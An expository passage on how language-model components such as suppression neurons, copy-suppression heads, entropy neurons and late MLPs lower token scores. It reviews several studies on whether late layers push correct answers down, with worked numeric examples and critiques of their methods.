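Because the final state is the sum of everything the components wrote, researchers can split a token's final logit into one share per component. This method is direct logit attribution. The share of component $c$ in the logit of token $v$ is

$$\frac{w_v \cdot o_c}{\sigma},$$

where $o_c$ is the vector that the component writes, $w_v$ is the token's row in the unembedding, and $\sigma$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the whole state. A negative share means that the component lowers the token's score.

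In an invented example with two coordinates, the answer's row is (1, 0), a rival's row is (0, 1), and the components' outputs add up to (7, 1). The root mean square of 7 and 1 is 5, so the normalisation divides by 5.

| Component | Vector written | Share of answer's logit | Share of rival's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier layers | (6, 0) | +1.2 | 0 |
| A late attention head | (3, 0) | +0.6 | 0 |
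| The final MLP | (−2, 1) | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Direct logit attribution overstates the final MLP's effect here because it holds $\sigma$ fixed. By its count, the MLP lowers the answer's logit by 0.4 and raises the rival's by 0.2, cutting the answer's lead by 0.6. Without the MLP, however, the state would be (9, 0), the normalisation would divide by about 6.4, and the answer's logit would be 1.41. The MLP's real effect on that logit is therefore close to zero, and it cuts the lead by only about 0.2. Real states have far more coordinates, and a single component usually changes the scale much less. The exceptions are entropy neurons, which act mainly through the scale, so direct logit attribution largely misses their effect.

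The method also ignores indirect effects. A head can change what later layers write, and those changes count towards the later layers' shares.

### Neurons that lower groups of tokens

Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron writes one fixed vector, multiplied by how active the neuron is. A neuron's pattern of direct effects on the vocabulary can therefore be calculated from the weights alone. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* calculated these patterns for five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random initial weights. Some neurons, which the paper calls prediction neurons, raise the scores of a small group of related tokens and leave most others almost unchanged. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a group instead. For example, one lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

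Prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the halfway point of the network, until the very end, where there is a sudden shift to suppression neurons. All five versions showed this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters broadly showed it too.

Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they lower. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years tends to fire just before a year, so it often lowers the right token's score. The paper suggests that such a neuron responds when a year is plausible but not certain. Many neurons would then raise or lower the scores of years together, and their separate errors would partly cancel. This explanation is inferred from the weights and from when the neurons fire, and it doesn't show how often a suppression neuron moves the right token out of first place.

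In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) included these neurons in a proposal that language models work in four stages. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer or, in Pythia, was a swap of the last two.

| Proposed stage | What happens | Main evidence |
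|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | The model joins nearby tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins the output, and early attention stays close by |
| Feature engineering | It builds up information about meaning | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the output |
| Prediction ensembling | It turns that information into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear after the halfway point |
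| Residual sharpening | It removes content that no longer helps the prediction | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that individual tokens may go through them differently. We can also tell from the neuron count only where suppression neurons are, not whether the content they remove is out of date.

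Suppression sharpens the distribution when it lowers a runner-up's score, but flattens it when it lowers the top token's. Curth and colleagues connect the late flattening they saw on the family stories to earlier research on factual recall, which found that the final layer counteracts overconfidence.

### A head that suppresses copying

Repeating words from the prompt is often a good strategy, since a name that has appeared once is likely to appear again. It can also go wrong. Given "All's fair in love and", GPT-2 Small's earlier layers predict a second "love". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced how one attention head in the model's second-to-last layer counters this:

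1. Earlier layers raise the logit of a token that is already in the prompt, here "love".
2. The head attends from the current position back to that token.
3. It writes a vector that lowers the token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

A test of the head's output calculated how every logit would change if the head attended to just one token, and repeated this for each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of 50,257. A second test, of the head's attention, used a state that pointed along one token's unembedding row, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended most strongly to that same token.

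These calculations use idealised inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also tested ordinary web text. They stripped away everything the head does except lowering attended tokens that the logit lens showed as likely. They then scored how much of the head's effect remained:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}.$$

Each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the normal output. The numerator is measured with the stripped-down head, and the denominator with the head's direct effect replaced by its average. The score was 76.9%, so if replacing the direct effect gave a divergence of 0.100, the stripped-down head would give about 0.023. Copy suppression is therefore most of what this head does, at least through its direct path to the output.

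The same head can lower the score of a correct answer. In one test sentence, John and Mary go to a store, and then Mary hands a bottle of milk to someone. The missing last word should be "John". Three earlier heads copy "John" towards the output, and the suppression head then lowers its score, as it does for other copied tokens. The reduction is too small to change GPT-2 Small's top prediction. In a plot by layer, the score for "John" could therefore peak and then fall even when the model answers correctly.

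GPT-2 Medium has similar heads, and Pythia models show a weaker form of the behaviour. McDougall and colleagues did not work out the mechanism in those models in the same detail.

### Late MLPs that lower the leading token

Whole MLP layers can also lower the top token's score. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top token across 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and found that late MLP layers often lowered that score.

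The researchers then removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. A later attention layer sometimes compensated by raising the token's logit more than usual, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The late MLPs also lowered the logit less than usual. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If one of these layers normally added 2.0 to the token's logit, removing it would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6.

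At layer 23, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variation in how later layers responded, and almost all of that response came from their MLPs. These MLPs therefore seem to react to how high a token's score already is, not just to the text.

McGrath and colleagues chose prompts that the model completes correctly and followed the token that ranked first at the end. They found that this token's score fell, but because it still finished first, the experiment can't show suppression making a token lose its lead.

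Compensation by other components makes it harder to prove that a suppressing component caused a reversal. GPT-2 Small has a second copy-suppressing head in its last layer, which suppresses a token less when the first head has already lowered it. When McDougall and colleagues removed the first head, the second often made up for part of the lost suppression. An answer's score might therefore stay low even after the head that lowered it is removed. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem because it uses the unaltered run, so removal and attribution work best together.

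Suppression heads can compensate for the removal of earlier heads by suppressing less. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three heads that copy "John", reduced suppression by the two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which began to raise the score of "John" once the usual heads no longer did.

### Neurons that lower confidence

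Entropy neurons lower the top token's probability without targeting any token in particular. Stolfo and colleagues tested one of the strongest, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer, by capping its activity at its average and comparing the prediction error on each token with and without the cap. The neuron slightly increased the error when the model was right and prevented very large errors when the model was confidently wrong. In one case, the model gave a high probability to "Mes" continuing as "Mesotherapy", but the text continued differently, and the neuron reduced the resulting error.

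Copying is one of the situations that activate neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages, each repeated once, so that it could predict the second copy with high confidence. Capping the neuron's activation during the second copy reduced the entropy (spread) of the predicted distribution by up to 70%, so the neuron normally tempers the model's confidence when it copies. Disabling an induction head, which helps the model continue repeated text, made the neuron much less active.

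The same paper also describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. Unlike entropy neurons, these can reorder tokens. Suppose "the" is 5,000 times as common as "Warsaw". The difference in log frequency is about 8.5, so a neuron that lowers logits by 0.1 per unit of log frequency raises the logit of "Warsaw" by 0.85 relative to that of "the". One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers common tokens and raises rare ones. This brings the model's output closer to real token frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

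Token-specific suppression can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of confidence. Balogh describes ten neurons in GPT-2 Small's final MLP as suppressing wrong candidates, and removing these neurons raised perplexity by 1.3%. Two of the ten, neurons 584 and 2378, are also among the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues identified, whose direct effects on the logits are close to zero. Sorting the vocabulary by a neuron's direct effect always puts some tokens at the bottom, even if every effect is tiny. Part of the 1.3% increase may therefore come from losing control of confidence rather than from failing to suppress wrong candidates.

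### Cancellation in newer models

Most of these measurements come from GPT-2 and Pythia. Several newer model families show a different kind of cancellation, which is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine of the angle between the vectors that different layers write. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the cosine between the vectors from neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

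That is far more than chance would produce, since the cosine between random vectors with 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Patrawala and colleagues also compared each layer's output with randomly drawn outputs of the next layer, to account for directions that a layer favours on all text. A typical case was still about three standard deviations from that baseline. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly at right angles to each other or in similar directions.

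The researchers suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit. If the answer were among the removed features, a lens would show its score rising at one layer and falling at the next. This remains only a possibility, because the cosine compares whole vectors and doesn't isolate the answer's direction. The cancellation is most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation such as colons and line breaks, where many test prompts end.

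GPT-2 and Phi models don't show this pattern, so results from GPT-2 are a poor guide to brief dips in the middle layers of Llama or Qwen models, even if late suppression works similarly in all three.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified neurons by their weights in several models that repeat their layers. When a model has a coda, a final block that runs only once, its prediction and suppression neurons tend to be there. The repeated layers can then update the state without turning it into a next-token prediction on each pass.

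Ouro has no coda, so those neurons are in its repeated layers. On multiple-choice science questions, its logit-lens accuracy fell and recovered within each of the later repetitions. Blayney and colleagues suggest that each new pass starts by converting the state back from the form suited to output. If so, the dip is a regular part of the model's computation and doesn't mean the model has lost the answer.

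### Suppression develops later in training than copying

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a reversal over training time instead of depth. They took Pythia models saved at different points in training and tested whether each model's final output favored the right name or the repeated one on prompts like the sentence about John and Mary.

Accuracy in the 160-million-parameter model started near 50%, fell to 32% at step 2,000 of 143,000, and later rose almost to the maximum. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine other runs, which used different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. Meanwhile, the model's error on general text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

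At the low point, a group of heads was already copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the right name's logit rose by 0.80 relative to the wrong one's. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name.

The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model had hardly begun to work:

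| Training step | Attention to the second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

In a test of whether this head could fix the error, copying its final weights into the early model and changing nothing else raised accuracy from 32% to 69%. Across the three main model sizes, copying the head closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and finished models in the right name's average lead. The head accounts for a large part of the recovery, but other components also contribute.

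In these models, suppression lowers the wrong name's score, but the head that McDougall and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small lowers the right name's score on the same kind of sentence. We therefore can't tell whether a component helps or harms on a given prompt just from finding that it suppresses a token.

Neurons in the late layers also seem to settle into stable roles. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. More than 90% of those in layers 10 and 11 kept this property between later points in training, while those in the middle layers changed more.

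### Why would training favour suppression?

McDougall and colleagues consider three reasons why copy-suppressing heads might form. The heads might reduce overconfidence, or they might correct earlier heads that copy too much. They might also offset the fact that models tend to predict their current input token again when they use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output. This can't be the only reason, because the Pythia models use two separate matrices and still show some copy suppression.

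The order that Dahiya and Blondin observed fits the correction of eager copying, since suppression would be useless before there was anything to suppress. They don't claim to know why copying comes first, and the order of the training data could also be responsible. Reducing overconfidence remains plausible too. By McDougall and colleagues' measure, their head makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident, while most heads do the opposite. (The paper also states that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which is hard to square with that result.)

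The two reasons overlap, because training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A confident mistake is very costly, while extra confidence in a right answer gains little. Suppose that earlier layers favour a word from the prompt over a single rival, and that suppression lowers the word's probability to match how often it is actually right:

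| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| How often the copied word is right | 70% | 40% |
| Its probability before and after suppression | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.40 |
| Average training penalty | 0.93 → 0.61 | 1.05 → 0.67 |
| Average probability of the right token | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 70% → 70% | 40% → 60% |

In case A, the right token becomes less probable on average, but the penalty falls by a third. This may explain why Balogh found that GPT-2 Small's final MLP lowered the right token's probability by about 0.01 on average across all 204,800 tokens. The effect varied with how many of seven neurons that signal predictable text were active. On the least predictable tokens, where none were active, the MLP raised the right token's probability by 0.187 on average. The gain shrank as more of them became active and turned into a loss once five or more were. Balogh concludes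 that the layer does harm on predictable text and that skipping it there might improve predictions. But training does not optimise average probability, and Balogh did not test how skipping the layer would affect perplexity.

In case B, suppression moves the copied word out of first place every time. On 40% of the prompts, that word was the right answer, so a plot by layer would show the correct answer dropping from first place at the end. On the other 60%, suppression corrects a mistake. Someone who studied only the model's errors would find the first group but not the second, and would wrongly conclude that the component is a defect.

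## When a wrong answer wins, was the right one pushed down or overtaken?

A right answer can lose first place because later layers lower its score, or because they raise another answer's score more than its own. Its rank and probability can fall by the same amount either way. The right answer may also never have ranked first, since a hidden state can contain the information needed for an answer without giving that answer a high score.

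### Counting letters

Datta and colleagues argue that late layers actively suppress right answers. They asked models how many times a letter appears in a word, such as "i" in "distribution". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often across 10,000 prompts, so guessing would score 33%. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters scored close to that, and instruction-tuned versions mostly scored about 40%.

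Linear probes could nevertheless decode the count from the models' states. Probes at the last token of the word were more than 80% accurate on held-out words at most layers in every model. They worked whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%.

These probes may detect information about the word's spelling rather than an answer the model has computed. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so the probe for "p" needed to detect only how many times "p" occurs in the word. The model must also pick out the letter that the question asks about. A single probe that read the requested count for any letter would be better evidence that the model had computed the answer.

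To look for suppression, they applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model answered wrongly, and tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's final answer}) - P(\text{correct count}).$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last layer's MLP, 9 at the last layer's attention and 8 at its MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the correct count.

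But they acknowledge that the gap also grows when the wrong answer gains probability. If "1" rose from 0.3 to 0.5 while the correct count stayed at 0.2, the gap would grow by 20 points. They also report that Qwen's last layer raised the probability of its usual answer by about 30%. If that means 30 percentage points on the same prompts, the correct count must have gained about 13 points in that layer, since the gap grew by only 17.

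Choosing prompts that the model gets wrong also guarantees that the probability gap between its final answer and the correct count must grow somewhere. The gap is close to zero in early layers, where neither number is likely to have much probability, but by the last layer the final answer must be more probable. The measurement shows where the gap grows.

The Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts, but the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to most prompts, whatever the word. This suggests a simpler explanation: a late layer may raise "1" regardless of the correct count, which helps when the right answer is 1 and hurts when it is 2 or 3. We could test this by checking whether the late components lower "2" more when 2 is correct than when 3 is correct.

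Patching gives more direct evidence of suppression by one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer. Datta and colleagues copied the head's output from a prompt where the model favoured the correct count into a prompt with a different count. This moved the model's output away from the first prompt's count by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. The head therefore works against the correct count, but on prompts where the model favours that count anyway. GPT-2 Small's copy-suppressing head similarly lowers "John" without changing the answer. To show that such components cause the errors, researchers would have to remove them on prompts the model gets wrong and see whether the correct count wins.

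### Counting repeated words

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) applies this kind of removal to a similar task. Each model had to count the word "apple" in a prompt that repeats it ten times, separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models correctly answered 10.

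In Llama-3.2-1B, linear probes predicted the number of repetitions almost perfectly from the first layer on (R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect). But Venkatesh trained and tested them on just 13 prompts, which differed only in how many times the word "apple" appeared. Each extra "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could get the same score by reading the prompt's length. The score also doesn't show whether the model can use that information as a count.

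The logit lens shows no lead for the right answer, 10, in the late layers of this model. The MLP at layer 14 of 16 changed the top-ranked number from 12 to 8. "10" stayed in the top five until the end but never overtook "8". The top-ranked number entering the layer was 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15, so the MLP replaced one wrong number with another, and neither tracked the count.

Setting this MLP's output to zero did not correct the model's wrong answers. When Venkatesh tried it, the model still answered 8 for lists of nine to eleven words, and its answer for lists of twelve or fifteen words changed from 8 to 16. For a list of eight words, its answer changed from 8, which was correct, to 7. The MLP therefore affects the answer, but there is no sign that it was suppressing a correct one.

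The evidence is stronger in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. For ten words, "10" was the top number at layers 24 and 25, before the MLP at layer 26 put "14" first. This is a peak followed by a loss. The lead could be partly luck, because the top number before that MLP was also 10 for lists of eleven and twelve. However, Venkatesh then replaced the MLP's output with its average from lists of different words:

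| Words in the list | Answer with the MLP replaced |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 |
| 12 | 13 |
| 15 | 14 |

These answers are all within one of the true count, so the rest of the model had a fairly good estimate that this MLP normally overrides. Setting the MLP's output to zero worked less well and left the answer for ten words at 14.

The MLP's effect also depended on the format. With spaces between the words, it favoured "14" over "10" by 1.75 logits. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars, it favoured "10" by 2.1 to 4.1 logits, and the model answered correctly. Since these figures are differences between two logits, they don't show whether the MLP lowered "10" or raised "14". Venkatesh notes that the analysis of internal components used one prompt per condition.

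### Reading the right answer to a factual question

Ruscio and Thompson studied a larger sample of 500 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about things like birthplaces and authors. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a question as a failure if the right answer's first token did not have the highest final score among tokens that contain a letter or digit. Each model failed on between 358 and 426 questions.

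They describe each failure by its selection margin, the right answer's final logit minus that of its strongest rival:

$$M = z_a - z_b.$$

The right answer ranks first when $M$ is positive. If $h$ is the final state after normalisation and $w_a$ is the answer's row in the unembedding, the answer's logit is

$$z_a = w_a \cdot h = \lVert w_a\rVert\,(u_a\cdot h),$$

where $u_a$ is the row scaled to length 1. The length $\lVert w_a\rVert$ is fixed for each token, so the model can raise the logit only through $u_a\cdot h$, which Ruscio and Thompson call the answer's support.

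To find out whether the right answer was readable earlier, they compared it with up to eight decoys, which were the right answers to other questions of the same kind. For a question about a birthplace, the decoys were other people's birthplaces. An answer counted as readable if its best score between 40% and 90% of the model's depth beat every decoy's best score. They used three readers:

- the logit lens;
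- a "tuned reader", an affine map from each layer's state to the final state, fitted without reference to the right answers;
- a probe trained to tell right answers from decoys.

A trained probe might pick out certain tokens for reasons unrelated to the question. The control was an identical probe trained with a randomly chosen candidate labelled as the right answer.

| Reader | Failures with a readable right answer |
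|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned reader | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| All three readers agree | 10–16% |

With eight decoys, blind guessing would put the right answer first 11% of the time, and the random-label control scored close to that. The trained probe beat the control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model, so some failures contain information about the right answer, though the readers often identified different ones.

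These are not counts of reversals, because the right answer only had to beat the decoys, which need not include the wrong answer that the model gave. A right answer ranked 300th in the vocabulary could count as readable if every decoy ranked lower.

### Raising the answer or changing its rival

Ruscio and Thompson edited the final state to test what would have been enough to make the right answer win. One edit set the right answer's support to the median level for right answers in questions the model answered correctly. Another set the rival's support to the median level for the strongest rival in those questions.

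| Edit | Failures in which the right first token then ranked first |
|---|---|
| Set the right answer's support | 83–92% |
| Set the rival's support | 3–8% |
| Set both | 86–97% |
| Change of the same size in a random direction | under 1% |

These results suggest that the right answer is too weak, rather than a single rival being too strong. But the comparison favors that explanation. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 8, its strongest rival has 12 and a third token has 11. Raising the right answer to 14 puts it ahead of both, provided the edit doesn't raise them much, while lowering the strongest rival to 10 leaves the third token in the lead. Editing the rival could also strengthen it if its support was below the typical level.

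The first edit also requires knowing which answer is right. Giving the same support to a wrong city might make that city win just as often. Ruscio and Thompson used random directions as a control, but not wrong answers, and they say the edit shows what would be enough to correct the error, not what caused it.

They could predict almost exactly which failures the edit would leave unfixed. Raising the answer's support from $\pi$ to a target $T$ also moves the rival's logit, because the two tokens' rows are not at right angles. The rival's remaining lead is

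$$e = z_b + (T-\pi)(u_a\cdot w_b) - T\lVert w_a\rVert.$$

The first two terms are the rival's new logit and the last is the answer's. For example, if the rows have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3, raising the answer's logit from 8 to 14 also raises the rival's by 1.8. A rival that started at 12 ends at 13.8 and narrowly loses, while one that started at 13 ends at 14.8 and still wins.

The remaining lead was positive in 7% to 16% of failures, and none of those recovered. Across five Qwen3 models, the share of failures with a positive remaining lead fell from 51% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 14% in the largest (14 billion), while the share that the edit fixed rose from 47% to 85%. A strong rival is therefore a bigger obstacle in some small models.

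### Were the readable answers erased?

Being readable at a middle layer evidently doesn't bring an answer close to winning. If it did, readable answers should need less help to win than unreadable ones. Ruscio and Thompson took each failure where the logit lens could read the right answer, paired it with a failure of similar margin where it couldn't, and raised the right answer's support in both. The readable answers recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference could be chance in three of them. The cause is unclear.

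Another experiment gives evidence against erasure. In failures where the right answer was readable, the researchers found the layer where the logit lens read it most strongly and removed the answer's direction from the state at that layer. The final margin fell by a further 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. The signal was therefore still helping the right answer at the output. If later layers had turned it against the answer, removing it would have raised the margin. Ruscio and Thompson treat this result as provisional because they may have matched some questions to the wrong layer in their records. The Qwen3 runs avoided that problem and showed a similar drop.

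They also compared prompts that asked the same question in different formats, where the model succeeded with one format and failed with another. This gave 18 to 45 pairs per model. They took the last token's state at the start of the final quarter of the layers in the successful run and copied it into the failing run. This recovered the right first token in 56% to 89% of pairs, while copying a state from a different question did so in at most 12%. The late layers therefore don't generally suppress the right answer whenever it reaches them. In these pairs, the failing run's state already lacked something that the successful run's state had by three quarters of the way through the layers.

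Late MLPs can also support the right answer. Copying only their outputs from the successful run recovered 50% to 90% of the failing runs. Copying only late attention outputs clearly beat copying outputs from a different question in just two of the eight models.

The wrong answer often seems to start with an advantage. When Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final states over all 500 questions and decoded that average, the model's wrong answer scored above the right one in 67% to 82% of failures. Tokens common in ordinary text tended to score higher with this average state. But removing the direction associated with frequency fixed only 2% to 5% of failures, compared with 1% to 2% for a random change of the same size.

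Getting the first token right often didn't produce the right answer either. When the researchers raised the correct first token's support during generation, the model began with that token in 83% to 93% of failures but completed a correct answer in only 31% to 38%. Sometimes the token also began another possible answer. Even the correct completions don't prove the model had been about to give that answer, because the first token is a strong hint.

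### Confident errors

Models sometimes give wrong answers with near certainty. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 0.95. The instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base versions. For Mistral-7B, the number rose from 97 to 1,366.

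With the logit lens, Mistral-7B's top token led the second by at most 0.3 logits through the first 85% of the layers. The lead then grew past 4 logits within three layers. This growth was nearly the same for confident right answers and confident wrong ones, so a late surge isn't a sign of error. The lead also can't show whether the right answer fell, because it compares only the top two tokens, which may not include the right answer.

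The right answer often ranked far below the wrong one by the final layer. This table covers confident errors by the instruction-tuned models. It uses the best rank among different spellings of the right answer's first token. PopQA includes many obscure facts, while TriviaQA has more familiar ones.

| Model | Questions | Median rank of the right answer | Below rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 42 | 35% |
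| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 16 | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 6% |

In Mistral-7B, the right answer trailed the model's answer by 9.8 logits on average, so the model's answer was typically about 18,000 times as probable. Huang and colleagues call this suppression, but a low rank doesn't show that the right answer ranked higher at an earlier layer. For obscure facts, they suggest that the model lacks the knowledge.

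They also write that linear probes confirm that the model doesn't retain the right token in a hidden form. But the probes they report tested whether a state came from a confident right answer or a confident wrong one. In three versions of Mistral-7B, the probes gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% to 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe could do this by detecting how well known the subject is, since models are more often right about famous subjects. The probes didn't test for the right token itself, so their results don't contradict Ruscio and Thompson's finding that some right answers are readable.

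### A late-suppression hypothesis that failed

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked directly for components that push an answer down. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 whether goals were short-term, such as cooking dinner for the family, or long-term, such as becoming a top chef in the city. They used 160 pairs of questions that the model answered correctly.

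In each pair, they copied the last token's state from one question's run into the other's, one layer at a time. Copying at layers 20 to 27 of 36 (numbered from 0) produced most of the switch to the first question's answer. That answer's probability rose early in this range, while the other option's fell more slowly and kept falling in the late layers.

When Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied only attention outputs, the first question's answer gained much more than the other option lost, so they guessed that late MLPs were pushing the other option down. Copying MLP outputs did not support this. At the layers where MLPs mattered most, they too mainly raised the first question's answer, and in one direction two of them also slightly raised the other option. The researchers conclude that the other option fell because of many small contributions rather than one suppressing component.

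The softmax function could produce this pattern even if no component lowered any logit. Suppose the other option starts 4 logits ahead, and each of four components raises the first question's answer by 2 logits. Probabilities here are on a log scale, the scale the study used:

| Components copied | Change in the answer's log probability | Change in the other option's |
|---|---|---|
| One | +1.9 | −0.1 |
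| All four | +4.0 | −4.0 |

A single component seems only to promote the answer, while the full state seems to suppress the other option just as strongly, even though the other option's logit never changes.

The study looked for components that make the wrong option less likely on questions the model gets right, so it can't rule out suppression of right answers in other settings. It did find one component, the last layer's MLP, that made the right answer less likely. Copying this MLP's output from a run where "short" was correct made "short" less likely, and copying it from a run where "long" was correct made "short" more likely. The model still answered all of these questions correctly.
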